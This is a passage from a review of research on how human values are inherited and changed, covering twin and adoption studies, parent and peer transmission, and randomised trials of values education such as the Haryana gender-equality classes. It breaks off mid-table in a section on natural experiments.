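A highly heritable trait can still change. Height is highly heritable, yet South Koreans grew much taller during the twentieth century as their diet improved. Similarly, a school could make every pupil care more about others without changing the heritability of benevolence. Heritability can also change without any change in people's genes. If all children had the same upbringing, their environments would differ less, and genes would account for a larger share of the remaining differences in the trait.

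Even a strong genetic influence leaves room for other causes. Hagenbeek and colleagues point out that schizophrenia is highly heritable, but people whose identical twin has it often don't develop it themselves.

There is also no single gene for a value. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016), the researchers gave 81 students a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to be tense and moody. The score combined more than 200,000 genetic variants, but it had explained only 0.6% of the differences in neuroticism in earlier research on over 60,000 people. Among the students, the score's correlations with the ten values rose and fell around Schwartz's circle roughly as the theory predicts. A sample this small can't establish much about values, but the result suggests how genes might affect them. Many variants could each make a child slightly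 more anxious, and an anxious child may come to care less about novelty.

### Twin studies of values

In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values. For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range is wide partly because the studies covered different values and many had small samples. It also leaves out non-significant estimates, which tend to be low. Influences shared by the family were generally weaker, while the non-shared environment, meaning influences that differ between twins in the same family, contributed to every value.

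Religious values may be an exception to the weak influence of the home. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* describes an earlier study in which adult twins rated Rokeach's values. Heritability was 50% for a group of values that included equality, freedom and national security, but only 17% for a religious group of salvation, obedience and forgiveness. Of the six groups of values, only the religious one showed a reliable effect of the shared environment.

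Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied eight of Schwartz's values in 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and in their parents. The last two columns show their estimates of the genetic and non-shared parts, adjusted for inconsistent answers to the questionnaire.

| Value | Identical twins' correlation | Same-sex fraternal twins' correlation | Genetic | Non-shared |
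|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.50 | 0.17 | 55% | 41% |
| Achievement | 0.49 | 0.04 | 62% | 38% |
| Power | 0.41 | 0.18 | 29% | 41% |
| Conformity | 0.40 | 0.22 | 37% | 48% |
| Self-direction | 0.38 | 0.19 | 62% | 31% |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 33% | 54% |
| Hedonism | 0.25 | 0.20 | 16% | 67% |
| Security | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0% | 77% |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.17 | 37% | 50% |

The simple formula gives an impossible result for achievement. Doubling the difference between the identical and fraternal twin correlations gives a heritability of 90%, which would make the shared environment −41%. Some genes may have an effect only in combination, and fraternal twins, unlike identical twins, seldom share the whole combination. The result may also be due to chance, because fraternal twins of opposite sexes correlated 0.20. Kandler and colleagues therefore compared several more complicated models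 and used the one that fitted each value best. For security, a model that fitted almost as well put the genetic part at about 16% before any correction for inconsistent answers, so the zero in the table is uncertain.

On average, what children picked up from their parents' values by non-genetic routes accounted for about 1% of the differences in values among children. Parents' and children's ratings of the same value correlated between about 0 and 0.24, so there was little resemblance to explain.

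Parents may still matter. To keep the children's questionnaire short, the researchers left out tradition, the value closest to religion. Also, if a father's lectures on hard work inspire one twin and annoy the other, twin studies count his influence as non-shared environment. Nor can twin studies detect influences that are the same in every family. Parents and children both rated benevolence highly and power lowest. If nearly all parents successfully teach that kindness matters more than being in charge, they will raise the average rating of benevolence without making any child more like her own parents than like other parents.

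### How far to trust the estimates

The twin method assumes that the environment makes identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. Critics object that identical twins often share friends and spend more time together, and that people treat them alike. Even a small effect of similar treatment can change the estimates. If it added 0.05 to the correlation of identical twins in the invented example, their correlation without it would be 0.40. The heritability would then be 30% instead of 40%, and the shared environment would be 10% instead of 5%.

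Hagenbeek and colleagues reply that researchers have tested this assumption many times and that it holds for most traits. One test uses identical twins whose parents wrongly believe they are fraternal. If similar treatment explained why identical twins are alike, these pairs should be less alike than other identical twins, but in most such studies they aren't. Identical twins may also be treated similarly because they behave alike. A cheerful child gets more smiles, and so does her cheerful twin. In that case their genes started the process, but the heritability estimate includes the effect of other people's smiles.

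Measurement error also distorts the estimates. If a child ticks a box carelessly, she will seem to differ from her twin, and this adds to the estimate for non-shared environment. Suppose 30% of the differences in the invented example are error. Once that error is removed, the genetic part rises from 40% to 57% of the remaining differences, and the non-shared part falls from 55% to 36%. Among Kandler's twins, a similar correction lowered the average non-shared part from 65% to 50%.

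That correction compares a child's answers to different questions about the same value on the same day, so it removes the effect of careless answers but not of moods. A boy who has just won a race may give high ratings on every question about success, and his answers will look consistent. The true non-shared part is therefore probably somewhat below 50%.

Couples also tend to resemble each other, especially in politics and religion. If they are alike partly because of their genes, fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that matter. If they shared 55% in the invented example, the heritability would be 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or 44%, and the shared environment would almost disappear. Assuming that fraternal twins share only half therefore makes genes look less important than they are. Treating identical twins more alike than fraternal twins has the opposite effect.

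### Authoritarianism and social dominance

Studies that include parents can deal with some of these problems. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) used data from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. *Authoritarianism* here means wanting order, obedience and established customs, and *social dominance orientation* means preferring that some groups, especially one's own, stand above others. Both are attitudes rather than values, though authoritarianism has much in common with Schwartz's conservation values, and social dominance orientation with his power value.

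Parents passed on authoritarianism partly through genes and partly through the environment they provided. Children with a genetic inclination towards authoritarianism also tended to grow up in homes that encouraged it. The researchers found little sign that parents passed on social dominance except through genes. They don't explain the difference. It may be that parents teach obedience and discipline openly every day, while few tell their children that some groups deserve to be on top.

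After correction for measurement error, the non-shared environment accounted for 14% of the differences in authoritarianism and 37% of those in social dominance. These figures are uncertain because each scale had only four questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent. The corrected models also missed one of the researchers' own standards for model fit. Still, the contrast between the two attitudes appeared with and without the correction.

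Kandler and colleagues expected genes to matter more in the older groups, as twins left home and chose their own friends and news. Earlier researchers had found this for political conservatism, and Miller had cited the same general trend as evidence against shard theory. But the genetic contribution didn't differ reliably between ages 15 and 27. Influences that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings became more important for authoritarianism, perhaps because adult twins keep influencing each other or have friends in common. The change could also reflect the twins' generations rather than their ages, because the three groups were born up to 14 years apart.

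### Adopted children

In ordinary families, culture can pass down the generations in the same pattern as genes. A girl who takes about half of her outlook from each parent will resemble her parents and siblings about as much as genes would predict. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, explains that to separate the two, researchers need families in which genes and upbringing come from different people.

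The blog's main example is a 1979 analysis of American IQ scores. Comparing only identical and fraternal twins gave a heritability of 56%. When the researchers added adoptive families and other relatives, and allowed for identical twins having more similar environments than fraternal twins, the best estimate of heritability was 33%, with culture passed on by parents accounting for another 27% of the variation. IQ isn't a value, but parents plausibly pass on religion and politics at least as deliberately as vocabulary.

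Studies that add relatives still need assumptions. In a German study of education, a model that assumed people choose partners for their education gave a heritability of 51%, while one that assumed they meet partners from similar backgrounds gave 36%. Both models fitted the data equally well. Kandler's two studies make an assumption like the first model's, so their division between genes and home could also change if it is wrong.

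Adoption studies offer a more direct comparison. If adopted children resemble the parents who raised them, shared genes can't be the reason. If biological children resemble their parents more than adopted children do, the extra resemblance probably comes from genes.

In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues made this comparison across 394 adoptive and biological families in Minnesota. The children were over 30, so most had had years to form their own views. For most of the seven attitudes studied, parents influenced their children through both genes and upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and socially liberal views, while upbringing did so for egalitarianism and for whether people placed themselves on the left or the right.

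The effect of the home seems to have lasted well into adulthood, which fits poorly with the 1% that Kandler and colleagues found for children's values. One reason may be that the studies asked about different things. A child can learn from dinner conversation which party her family supports, but few families discuss whether stimulation matters more than security. *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality*, an analysis of American twins and their relatives, similarly found that parents' cultural influence was much stronger for social attitudes than for personality.

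In adoption studies, genetic resemblance can look like an effect of the home if agencies place children with families like their birth families. This is unlikely to explain much in the Minnesota study, because many of the children came from abroad and agencies knew little about their birth parents. A more serious limit is that agencies screen adoptive parents, so few of these homes are very poor or neglectful. The study may therefore underestimate how much homes matter in general.

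In Sweden, public records allow researchers to study an adopted child's biological parents as well as the adoptive ones. *Pre-birth factors, post-birth factors, and voting* reports that adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to those whose biological mothers didn't vote. Sven Oskarsson and his colleagues later found that the adoptive home's influence was strongest at age 18 and the biological parents' influence was strongest at 50. This pattern suggests that a home's influence can weaken without disappearing, although people can pick up the habit of voting without thinking it important.

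### Parents, grandparents and friends

In the early 1980s the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues used ideas from genetics to study how culture spreads, and distinguished three routes. *Vertical* transmission runs from parents to children, *horizontal* transmission between people of the same age, and *oblique* transmission from unrelated older people, such as teachers, to the young. Oblique transmission tends to preserve traditions when a whole community presses the same view on each child, but it can change a culture quickly when one teacher or celebrity influences thousands of people.

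Cavalli-Sforza's team asked American students about their beliefs and habits and had them pass the same questions on to their parents and two friends. Students resembled their parents most in religion (a correlation of 0.57) and politics (0.32). Their correlations with friends were lower, at 0.20 for religion and 0.16 for politics.

In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026), Tamariz, Walker and colleagues repeated the exercise in Australia with 1,905 students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. They combined the answers into eight domains.

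| Domain | Students and parents | Students and friends |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Health | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Screen use | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Social life | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The correlations with parents for religion and politics are almost the same as those found forty years earlier in another country. The pattern also makes sense, since parents take children to church but have little control over what a 20-year-old watches. But none of these figures separates upbringing from genes, and the adoption study suggests that part of the resemblance in religiosity is genetic.

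Grandparents seem to influence students' values mostly through parents. Tamariz and colleagues estimated a link of 0.54 between grandparents' and parents' religiosity, and 0.50 between parents' and students'. Multiplying these gives an indirect link of 0.27 from grandparents to students. The direct link was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. For environmentalism, they found a reliable direct link of 0.17 as well as an indirect one.

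The researchers also sorted families by whether parents and friends were above or below average in each domain. When both were above average in environmentalism, 71% of students were too. The figure was 51% when only the parents were, 54% when only the friends were, and 38% when neither was. Parents and friends therefore seem to add to each other's influence. Students who were above average when neither their parents nor their friends were may have been influenced by teachers, the media or their own thinking.

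#### Do friends influence each other or choose each other?

Students may resemble their friends because they chose friends who already agreed with them. One strong hint of this in the Australian data is that students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religion, though many of these friends and grandparents had probably never met. This is probably because people find friends within their own community. A Jewish student often has Jewish friends, and an international student may have recruited friends from home.

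Tamariz and colleagues cite other studies that accounted for the fact that people choose their friends and still found that friends influence each other. Their own survey can't show how large that influence is, because it collected data on students and their friends only after the friendships had formed. Researchers would learn more by studying roommates whom a university had paired at random, because those students didn't choose each other.

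The sample has other limits. Most of the students were women. Many students also recruited nobody, so the friends and relatives who took part may be unusually close to the students who recruited them. That could make families and friends look more alike than they usually are.

### Kohn's thesis about work

The sociologist Melvin Kohn thought that many of parents' values come from their jobs. In *Class and Conformity* (1969), he reported on a survey of more than 3,000 American men. Middle-class fathers tended to want their children to be responsible and think about their reasons for acting, while working-class fathers put more weight on obeying rules.

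Kohn's explanation was *occupational self-direction*, or how much a job lets people use their own judgement. Jobs allow more of it when the work is complex, varied and not closely supervised. An architect who succeeds by thinking for herself learns that independence leads to success, and she teaches her children the same. If a man works on an assembly line, he learns that people get fired for ignoring instructions, so he teaches his children to follow them. Both parents may be giving sensible advice for the jobs their children are likely to get, but this can pass inequality from one generation to the next.

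Kohn never tested whether the children ended up in jobs like their parents'. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* (Burger, Mele and colleagues, 2025) did, using a study that began with 1,139 ninth-graders in St. Paul, Minnesota, in 1988 and followed them to the age of 37 or 38. Parents with more independent jobs cared more about the rewards of the work itself, such as autonomy and the chance to learn. Their children tended to care about these things too, and those who did tended to get more education and have more independent jobs in their late thirties.

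These results support each link in Kohn's chain but do not rule out other explanations. Schooling may matter more than work. Burger and colleagues cite an analysis of 19 American surveys from 1986 to 2016, in which parents' education predicted the values they wanted in their children much better than their occupation did. For this reason, they treated education and occupation separately in their own analysis. People who already value independence may also look for independent jobs, just as Bardi's psychology students had chosen a subject that suited them.

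Genes are harder to rule out. Twin studies, including one of twins who grew up apart, have found that work values are partly heritable. An architect and her daughter might both like independence for genetic reasons, and both find work that offers it, even if the mother's job didn't shape either one's values. Repeating the study with adoptive families would help to separate the effects of genes from those of the parent's job.

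### Identical twins who differ

Identical twins who grow up together are the closest most people come to having a double, yet their value priorities often differ. Their correlation shows by how much. If scores follow a bell curve, then

average gap between twins ÷ average gap between two random people = √(1 − correlation)

Correcting for inconsistent answers implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between the identical twins in Kandler's young sample, so they differed about 71% as much as two children picked at random. Adult identical twins can be much more alike in their attitudes. In an earlier German study that combined people's own answers with ratings by others who knew them, identical twins correlated 0.88 in authoritarianism and 0.66 in social dominance, so they differed about 35% and 58% as much as two random people.

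Nobody has identified most of the causes of these differences. One twin may have a different best friend, a long illness or a teacher who takes a liking to her. Twins can also interpret the same event differently. Even their genes aren't always identical. When researchers sequenced the DNA of 381 pairs of Icelandic twins, the typical pair differed by 14 mutations, though there is no reason to think many of these affect values. Chance may also affect how each brain develops, as Pugh suggested with his diverging production schedules.

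These studies show that two people with nearly the same genes, raised in the same home, can rank their values differently. In that sense, similar minds can hold different values. But twins don't have identical brains or experiences, so we can't learn from this evidence whether two people who shared both would still differ. We also can't learn much about people with the same knowledge and powers of reasoning, since a nine-year-old hasn't had time to think most of her values through.

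Twins' values also differ mostly in degree. On the six-step scale, the identical twins in Kandler's study typically differed by about half a step in how much they cared about benevolence, while the average child rated benevolence more than two steps above power. One twin may care noticeably more than the other about helping people, but it would be unusual for either to care more about being in charge than about helping.

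## Randomised trials of teaching values

A randomised trial can show what happens when a school tries to change its pupils, which twin and adoption studies can't do because they describe influences already at work. Suppose pupils at a school with weekly kindness lessons are kinder than pupils at the school down the road. The lessons may have worked, but the head who introduced them may also hire unusually kind teachers, or the school may attract families that already value kindness. If researchers draw lots to decide which schools give the lessons, the two groups of schools will on average be alike in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure.

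A randomised trial of teaching values needs many schools. With only one school in each group, a single gifted teacher could account for the whole difference, however many pupils answered the questionnaire.

Even with random assignment, pupils can outscore the control group just by learning which answers adults like. So it matters whether researchers measured values, attitudes, behaviour or *perceived norms* (what people think others do or approve of).

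### Short exercises

In the late 1960s, Rokeach developed a method called *self-confrontation* at Michigan State University. Students ranked 18 values, and he then showed them that students there put freedom first on average and equality eleventh. The message, as Brown recounts in a thesis from the same university, was that they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and that opponents of civil rights ranked the two values furthest apart. Students in the control group ranked the values but heard none of this.

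Rokeach thought people live with many such inconsistencies without noticing, and that a student who notices one becomes dissatisfied with herself and can get rid of the feeling by caring more about equality. More than a year later, students who had heard the message still ranked equality higher than before. They were also more likely than the control group to respond to a civil rights organisation's written invitation to join.

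The message still had an effect when Brown replaced freedom with happiness but kept the comparison with opponents of civil rights. The effect disappeared when he also replaced civil rights with labour unions. The students may therefore have reacted less to a contradiction in their values than to finding that they resembled people they disapproved of.

The method also seems to help people lose weight. *Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports a trial with 87 overweight adults, following an earlier finding that successful slimmers valued wisdom more than happiness. Participants who went through self-confrontation lost more weight over two months than those in a discussion group or an untreated group, and the difference lasted another year. The trial was small, but it measured weight, which participants could not change by giving an approved answer. *Inducing Change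 in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* (1994), a review of research on the method, found support for long-term effects but no settled explanation of them.

*The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes how Rokeach and his colleagues took the method to television. One evening in 1979, the main stations in one part of Washington State all showed the same half-hour programme, which challenged viewers about how they ranked freedom, equality and a beautiful world. The city of Yakima, where stations didn't show it, served as a comparison. People who had watched without interruption later gave more money to causes related to these values. But people who choose to watch a whole programme about values may be more generous to begin with. Because the study compared only two areas, local differences could also explain much of the result.

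#### Experiments on Schwartz's values

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change the values on Schwartz's list. Most took place in laboratories with university students, and most aimed to increase benevolence or universalism. The experiments generally succeeded, with small to medium effects.

In one experiment, 175 British students compared their ranking of values with an invented ranking attributed to their peers. They then read about people who held the value at the top and wrote down why their peers might admire it. The students came to rate that value higher and the opposite values lower. In another experiment, German teenagers aged 13 to 15 watched scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives away his savings and goes to live in Alaska. Their universalism values rose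 by 0.40 standard deviations, and their conservation values fell by 0.53.

Other experimenters found that making people think about their own death, or remember a time when a parent had comforted them, also raised their ratings of benevolence. People probably don't acquire values this way. Russo and colleagues distinguish changing how much a value matters from merely bringing it to mind, but it's hard to tell the two apart from ratings collected a few minutes after an exercise.

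Only two of the 25 experiments included a follow-up after about a month or longer. One belonged to a series in which Sharon Arieli and her colleagues gave Israeli students a half-hour exercise. The students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us realise, ticked off kind things they had done, described one, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Immediately afterwards, their self-transcendence values were 0.53 standard deviations higher. In the experiment with a four-week follow-up, the effect was 0.43. But that experiment had only 29 students in each group, and a simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation.

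In the other trial, a Japanese researcher asked people to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Many ratings rose, but three months later the increase had lasted for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced some of these.

The review also includes a study of four volunteers whose values changed a great deal over 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated a space mission. Russo and colleagues infer that adapting to new surroundings may be the most effective way to change values, but a study of four people without a control group can't show whether this is true. The reviewers acknowledge that the results overall may also look too good because journals seldom publish failed experiments.

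### School programmes

In the best-known American trial of character education, seven programmes did not, on average, improve pupils' social skills, behaviour, schoolwork or views of their school. The Social and Character Development project, whose results the US Department of Education published in 2010, tested the programmes in 84 randomly assigned primary schools and followed more than 6,000 pupils from third to fifth grade. The programmes used lessons and whole-school activities to teach such things as respect, managing anger and settling quarrels. Pupils, parents and teachers answered questions on 20 outcomes, including empathy, helpfulness and aggression.

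However, many control schools were already teaching character in their own way. The trial therefore compared organised programmes with teachers' ordinary efforts, and can't show that those efforts achieve nothing.

Joseph Durlak and his colleagues found more favourable results in 2011 when they pooled 213 studies of school programmes in social and emotional skills. Pupils' positive social behaviour improved by 0.24 standard deviations and their attitudes by 0.23. In the few studies that followed pupils for at least six months, the improvements were 0.17 and 0.11. But only about half of the studies used random assignment, so the American trial is better evidence about the programmes it tested.

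#### Gender equality in Haryana

Classes with a narrower aim had a clearer effect in Haryana, a north Indian state with about 120 young boys for every 100 young girls. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, randomly chose 150 of 314 government schools to receive lessons on gender equality and surveyed about 14,000 pupils, who were about 12 at the start. Facilitators from Breakthrough, a human rights organisation, held 27 sessions of 45 minutes, roughly one every three weeks, over two and a half school years.

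In one session, pupils listed who did which chores at home. When they saw that women and girls did most of them, the facilitator asked whether this was fair, and why women cook at home while men have the higher-status job of cooking in restaurants. In other sessions, pupils practised skills such as persuading their parents to let them marry later. The lessons included both moral arguments for equal rights and practical ones, such as that children do better when their mothers are more educated.

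Three and a half months after the programme ended, attitudes among pupils in the programme schools were 0.18 standard deviations more favourable to gender equality than in the control schools. On the 17 questions about gender, 29.9% of their answers opposed equality, against 35.4% in the control schools, so the classes changed about 16% of the answers that would otherwise have opposed it. For comparison, girls in the control schools were 0.50 standard deviations more favourable to equality than boys.

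Two years later, the effect was 0.16 overall, 0.22 for boys and 0.11 for girls. The overall effect had declined slightly because, although pupils who had taken the classes became more favourable to equality in those two years, the control group did so slightly faster.

Pupils also reported more gender-equal behaviour, by 0.20 standard deviations shortly after the programme and 0.23 two years later. *The Impact of a School-Based Gender Attitude Change Program in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that the earlier effect was 0.26 for boys and 0.14 for girls. Boys said they did more chores, but girls didn't say they did fewer. Dhar and colleagues point out that a boy can decide to help, while a girl who wants to do less needs other people to agree.

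These are changes in attitudes, and it's unclear how much the underlying values changed. A boy who now thinks his sister should go to college may care more about equality, or he may only have learned that educated mothers raise healthier children. Because every class heard both kinds of argument, the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools* describes a follow-up eight years later, when the participants were about 20. The effect on attitudes was smaller but had lasted, and women who had taken the classes reported more personal freedom. The programme hadn't affected how much education they got, whether they worked or when they married. Further effects could appear as they get older, but so far the change in attitudes has not had the large practical consequences the organisers hoped for.

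The programme has nevertheless grown. J-PAL reports that, as of 2025, more than 6,250 schools in Punjab were using the curriculum and Odisha planned to introduce it in 23,000. Punjab planned to have ordinary teachers give the lessons, whereas Breakthrough had hired people partly for their lively teaching. The effect found in Haryana may therefore not carry over to Punjab.

### A mentor for a year

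Theories of internalisation and Haidt's account both suggest that personal relationships should matter more than lessons. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) offered a volunteer mentor for one year to a randomly chosen group of German primary-school children from disadvantaged families. The mentors, mostly university students, met their child about once a week for activities such as cooking or visiting a museum, and had no lessons on values to teach.

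The researchers measured children's *prosociality*, or readiness to consider other people's interests, through sharing games, survey questions about their trust in others, and mothers' reports of their everyday behaviour. Children in the mentoring group became more prosocial than those in the control group, and Kosse and colleagues still found a difference in a two-year follow-up. *Study Shows That Mentoring Eliminates Social Inequality*, on the German-based website tbd.community, notes that mentoring removed some of the differences between children from poorer and better-off homes.

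Mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, so gratitude may have biased their reports, but their mothers' gratitude wouldn't explain the children's generosity in the games. We don't know what produced the change. A child might copy a generous mentor, or might trust people more after an adult has turned up every week for a year. In the second case, the mentor may have changed what the child expects of others, and only indirectly what the child values.

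### Ethics classes and meat

If Haidt is right, a class on moral arguments should do little to change how students live. Early evidence seemed to support this. In a draft review also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel found only two studies of honesty and two of charitable donations, which together suggested no effect.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group led by a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.

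The researchers also had campus purchase records for 495 of the students. Among purchases of about five dollars or more, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Meat purchases showed no sign of rising again in the two months of records, according to an early report on the trial, Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*.

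Scientific American quotes one researcher, Strohminger, who found it hard to believe that a single day in class could have this effect and wondered whether another nudge might just as easily reverse it. Schwitzgebel guessed that social influence mattered most, since some classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned being vegetarian. He thought the video might also have helped, and that rational argument probably mattered least. His co-authors gave rational argument a larger role.

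In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, and showed half of them a video with footage from factory farms. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the video and those who didn't. Meat purchases again fell, and may have fallen more among students who saw the video. The comparison group for purchases was students who hadn't taken the classes, so only the test of the video was properly randomised.

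The video therefore isn't necessary to change students' opinions, but neither trial separates the effect of the argument from the effect of discussing it with others. Having some students read the article alone would help separate the two.

Even if the argument caused the change, it may not have taught anyone a new value. It starts from the principle that causing pain without a good reason is wrong, which most students already accept, and applies it to farm animals. Facts can have a similar effect. Andrew Jalil and his colleagues randomly assigned some students at an American college to hear a talk about meat's effects on the climate and health. The students who heard it bought less meat, and still did three years later.

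### Radio, television and online video

In 2009 the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported a trial of a radio drama in Rwanda, where the genocide of 1994 had killed more than half a million people. In the drama, two communities slide into violence, and some characters speak out against it and make friends in the other community. Paluck randomly assigned about a dozen real communities to hear either this drama or one about health. Groups in each community listened together to recorded episodes for a year.

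Listeners mostly didn't adopt the beliefs that the drama promoted, such as its explanation of how mass violence begins, but their perceptions of norms did change. They were more likely to think that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would advise their children to marry only within their own group. When Paluck's team gave each community a set of tapes and a player to share, groups that had heard the drama discussed more openly how to manage them, while the other groups tended to hand them to a local leader.

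Norms and values are hard to separate here, because a question about what someone tells their own children could measure either. Still, the result shows that a person may behave differently after learning what others approve of, even if their private beliefs stay the same.

Brief messages in ordinary entertainment have had less effect. Neuroskeptic's blog post *A Primetime Psychology Experiment* (2015) describes how Paluck and her colleagues placed messages in three Spanish-language dramas on American television, with about 1.2 million viewers a week. The researchers measured real behaviour, such as drink-driving arrests, and detected a few changes, but none was large or lasting.

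Online videos can reach people more cheaply. *Teaching Democracy* (Neundorf, 2025) reports a trial with over 90,000 people in 33 countries, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each person watched one randomly chosen video. Three of the videos defended democracy, one for its rights, one for its institutions and one for its economic results. The control video was about space exploration.

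On average, the democracy videos raised people's preference for democracy by 0.27 standard deviations, their rejection of authoritarian rule by 0.16, their knowledge of liberal democracy by 0.14 and their willingness to defend democracy by only 0.05. The 0.27 figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it is relative to the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, and few people change their answers much in one sitting. The average answer on preference for democracy moved by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The effects on preference for democracy and rejection of authoritarian rule were still detectable after ten days.

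Neundorf found that the videos about rights and institutions worked better than the one about the economy. However, 24% of people failed an attention check after the rights video, compared with 7% after the economy video. If the analysis excludes people who failed, the remaining viewers of the rights video may be unusually attentive, which could make its message look more persuasive than it is.

### Effect, duration and cost

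The trials measured different things, so the effects below aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Time per participant | Main effect | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arieli's exercise on kindness | Half an hour | Self-transcendence values up 0.53 standard deviations | 0.43 after four weeks, in a separate experiment |
| American character programmes | Up to three school years | None on average | End of the programmes |
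| Haryana classes | 20 hours over two and a half years | Attitudes up 0.18 | 0.16 after two years; smaller but present at the eight-year follow-up |
| German mentoring | About a meeting a week for a year | More prosocial behaviour | Still present at the two-year follow-up |
| First class on meat | A reading and a 50-minute discussion | Purchases with meat down from 52% to 45% | No sign of a return within two months |
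| Rwandan radio drama | Monthly sessions for a year | Perceived norms changed, most beliefs didn't | End of the year |
| Democracy videos | One short video | 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the question | Some effects detectable after ten days |

Short exercises produce some of the largest effects, but mostly in small groups of students tested almost immediately afterwards. The Haryana effect is smaller, but it comes from thousands of pupils and lasted for years. An effect of 0.18 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Three years of character education achieved less, so more teaching doesn't guarantee more change. Teaching may work better with a narrow aim. Many pupils in Haryana had probably never discussed whether their sisters should do all the housework, whereas American eight-year-olds had heard about respect and kindness many times.

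The cost depends largely on how many people one adult can reach. In Haryana, 15 facilitators covered 150 schools. If a class has 40 pupils, 20 hours of lessons take half an hour of a facilitator's time per pupil, whereas mentoring one child for two hours a week over 40 weeks takes 80 hours. Volunteers reduce the expense, but a country would need an enormous number of them to mentor every child. Videos are far cheaper still, and an organisation could show them repeatedly, but the Neundorf trial doesn't establish whether repetition would make the effect last.

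### Have participants only learned the approved answers?

After two and a half years of classes promoting equal opportunities for girls, the pupils in Haryana might have expressed support for equality just to please the interviewers. To check this, Dhar and colleagues used a test from before the classes began, which asked pupils whether they had 13 unusually virtuous traits, such as never being irritated by people who ask for favours. Pupils who claimed many of these traits presumably wanted approval, and they expressed more support for equality than other pupils. But this difference was the same in schools with and without the classes. Among pupils who claimed few of the traits, the classes still improved attitudes by 0.19 standard deviations.

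This is reassuring, but the test measures a general wish for approval. It could miss a boy who doesn't care whether an interviewer thinks he is patient but has learned from the classes what she wants to hear about girls.

The researchers therefore also measured behaviour. Two years after the programme, they invited pupils to phone in and sign a petition against dowry, with the names to appear in a local newspaper. In the control group, 15% signed. If the classes had affected signing as strongly as attitudes, about 21% of the pupils who took them would have signed. The actual increase was small and could have been due to chance. Girls from the programme were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to apply for a college scholarship, but this result was uncertain too.

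Some pupils may have exaggerated their new opinions. Others may have been sincere but afraid of what their families would say on seeing the newspaper. The petition can't distinguish between these explanations, and signing it also took more effort than ticking a box. Two tests of how quickly pupils associated boys and girls with certain words also showed no effect, though such tests may measure knowledge of stereotypes as well as a person's own view.

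The best evidence that pupils' attitudes really changed comes from relatives who never attended the programme. In the eight-year follow-up, participants' younger siblings and the fathers of participating boys had more egalitarian attitudes. A pupil who had learned only how to satisfy an interviewer would have little reason to bring the subject up at home. Girls' answers soon after the programme also suggest a real change, because they had become more favourable to women's employment but didn't think their neighbours had.

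In other trials, a wish to give approved answers can't explain the main results. Some trials measured what students did, such as buying less meat or, in Rokeach's work, replying to a civil rights organisation months later. The Rwandan listeners had heard for a year what the drama's makers wanted them to believe, but still said they disagreed with much of it.

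## Natural experiments: states that changed what schools teach

When a state changes what its schools teach, children born a year apart, or in neighbouring provinces, often get different lessons. Researchers can then compare these children almost as if they had been randomly assigned to the lessons, and they call this a *natural experiment*. It lets them study changes that no researcher could randomly assign, such as a Nazi or communist education, and a national textbook reaches far more children than any trial. Some of the best-known cases are attempts at *indoctrination*, which is teaching intended to make people hold a belief or value regardless of the reasons for or against it.

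### How a reform can stand in for an experiment

Suppose a province brings in a new politics textbook for pupils who start high school in 2008, while those who started in 2007 finish with the old one. Both groups rate their trust in the government from 1 to 5. They live in the same place and are nearly the same age, but young people's opinions may have been changing anyway. Researchers therefore subtract the difference between the same two year groups in a province that kept the old book.

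| | Started in 2007 | Started in 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
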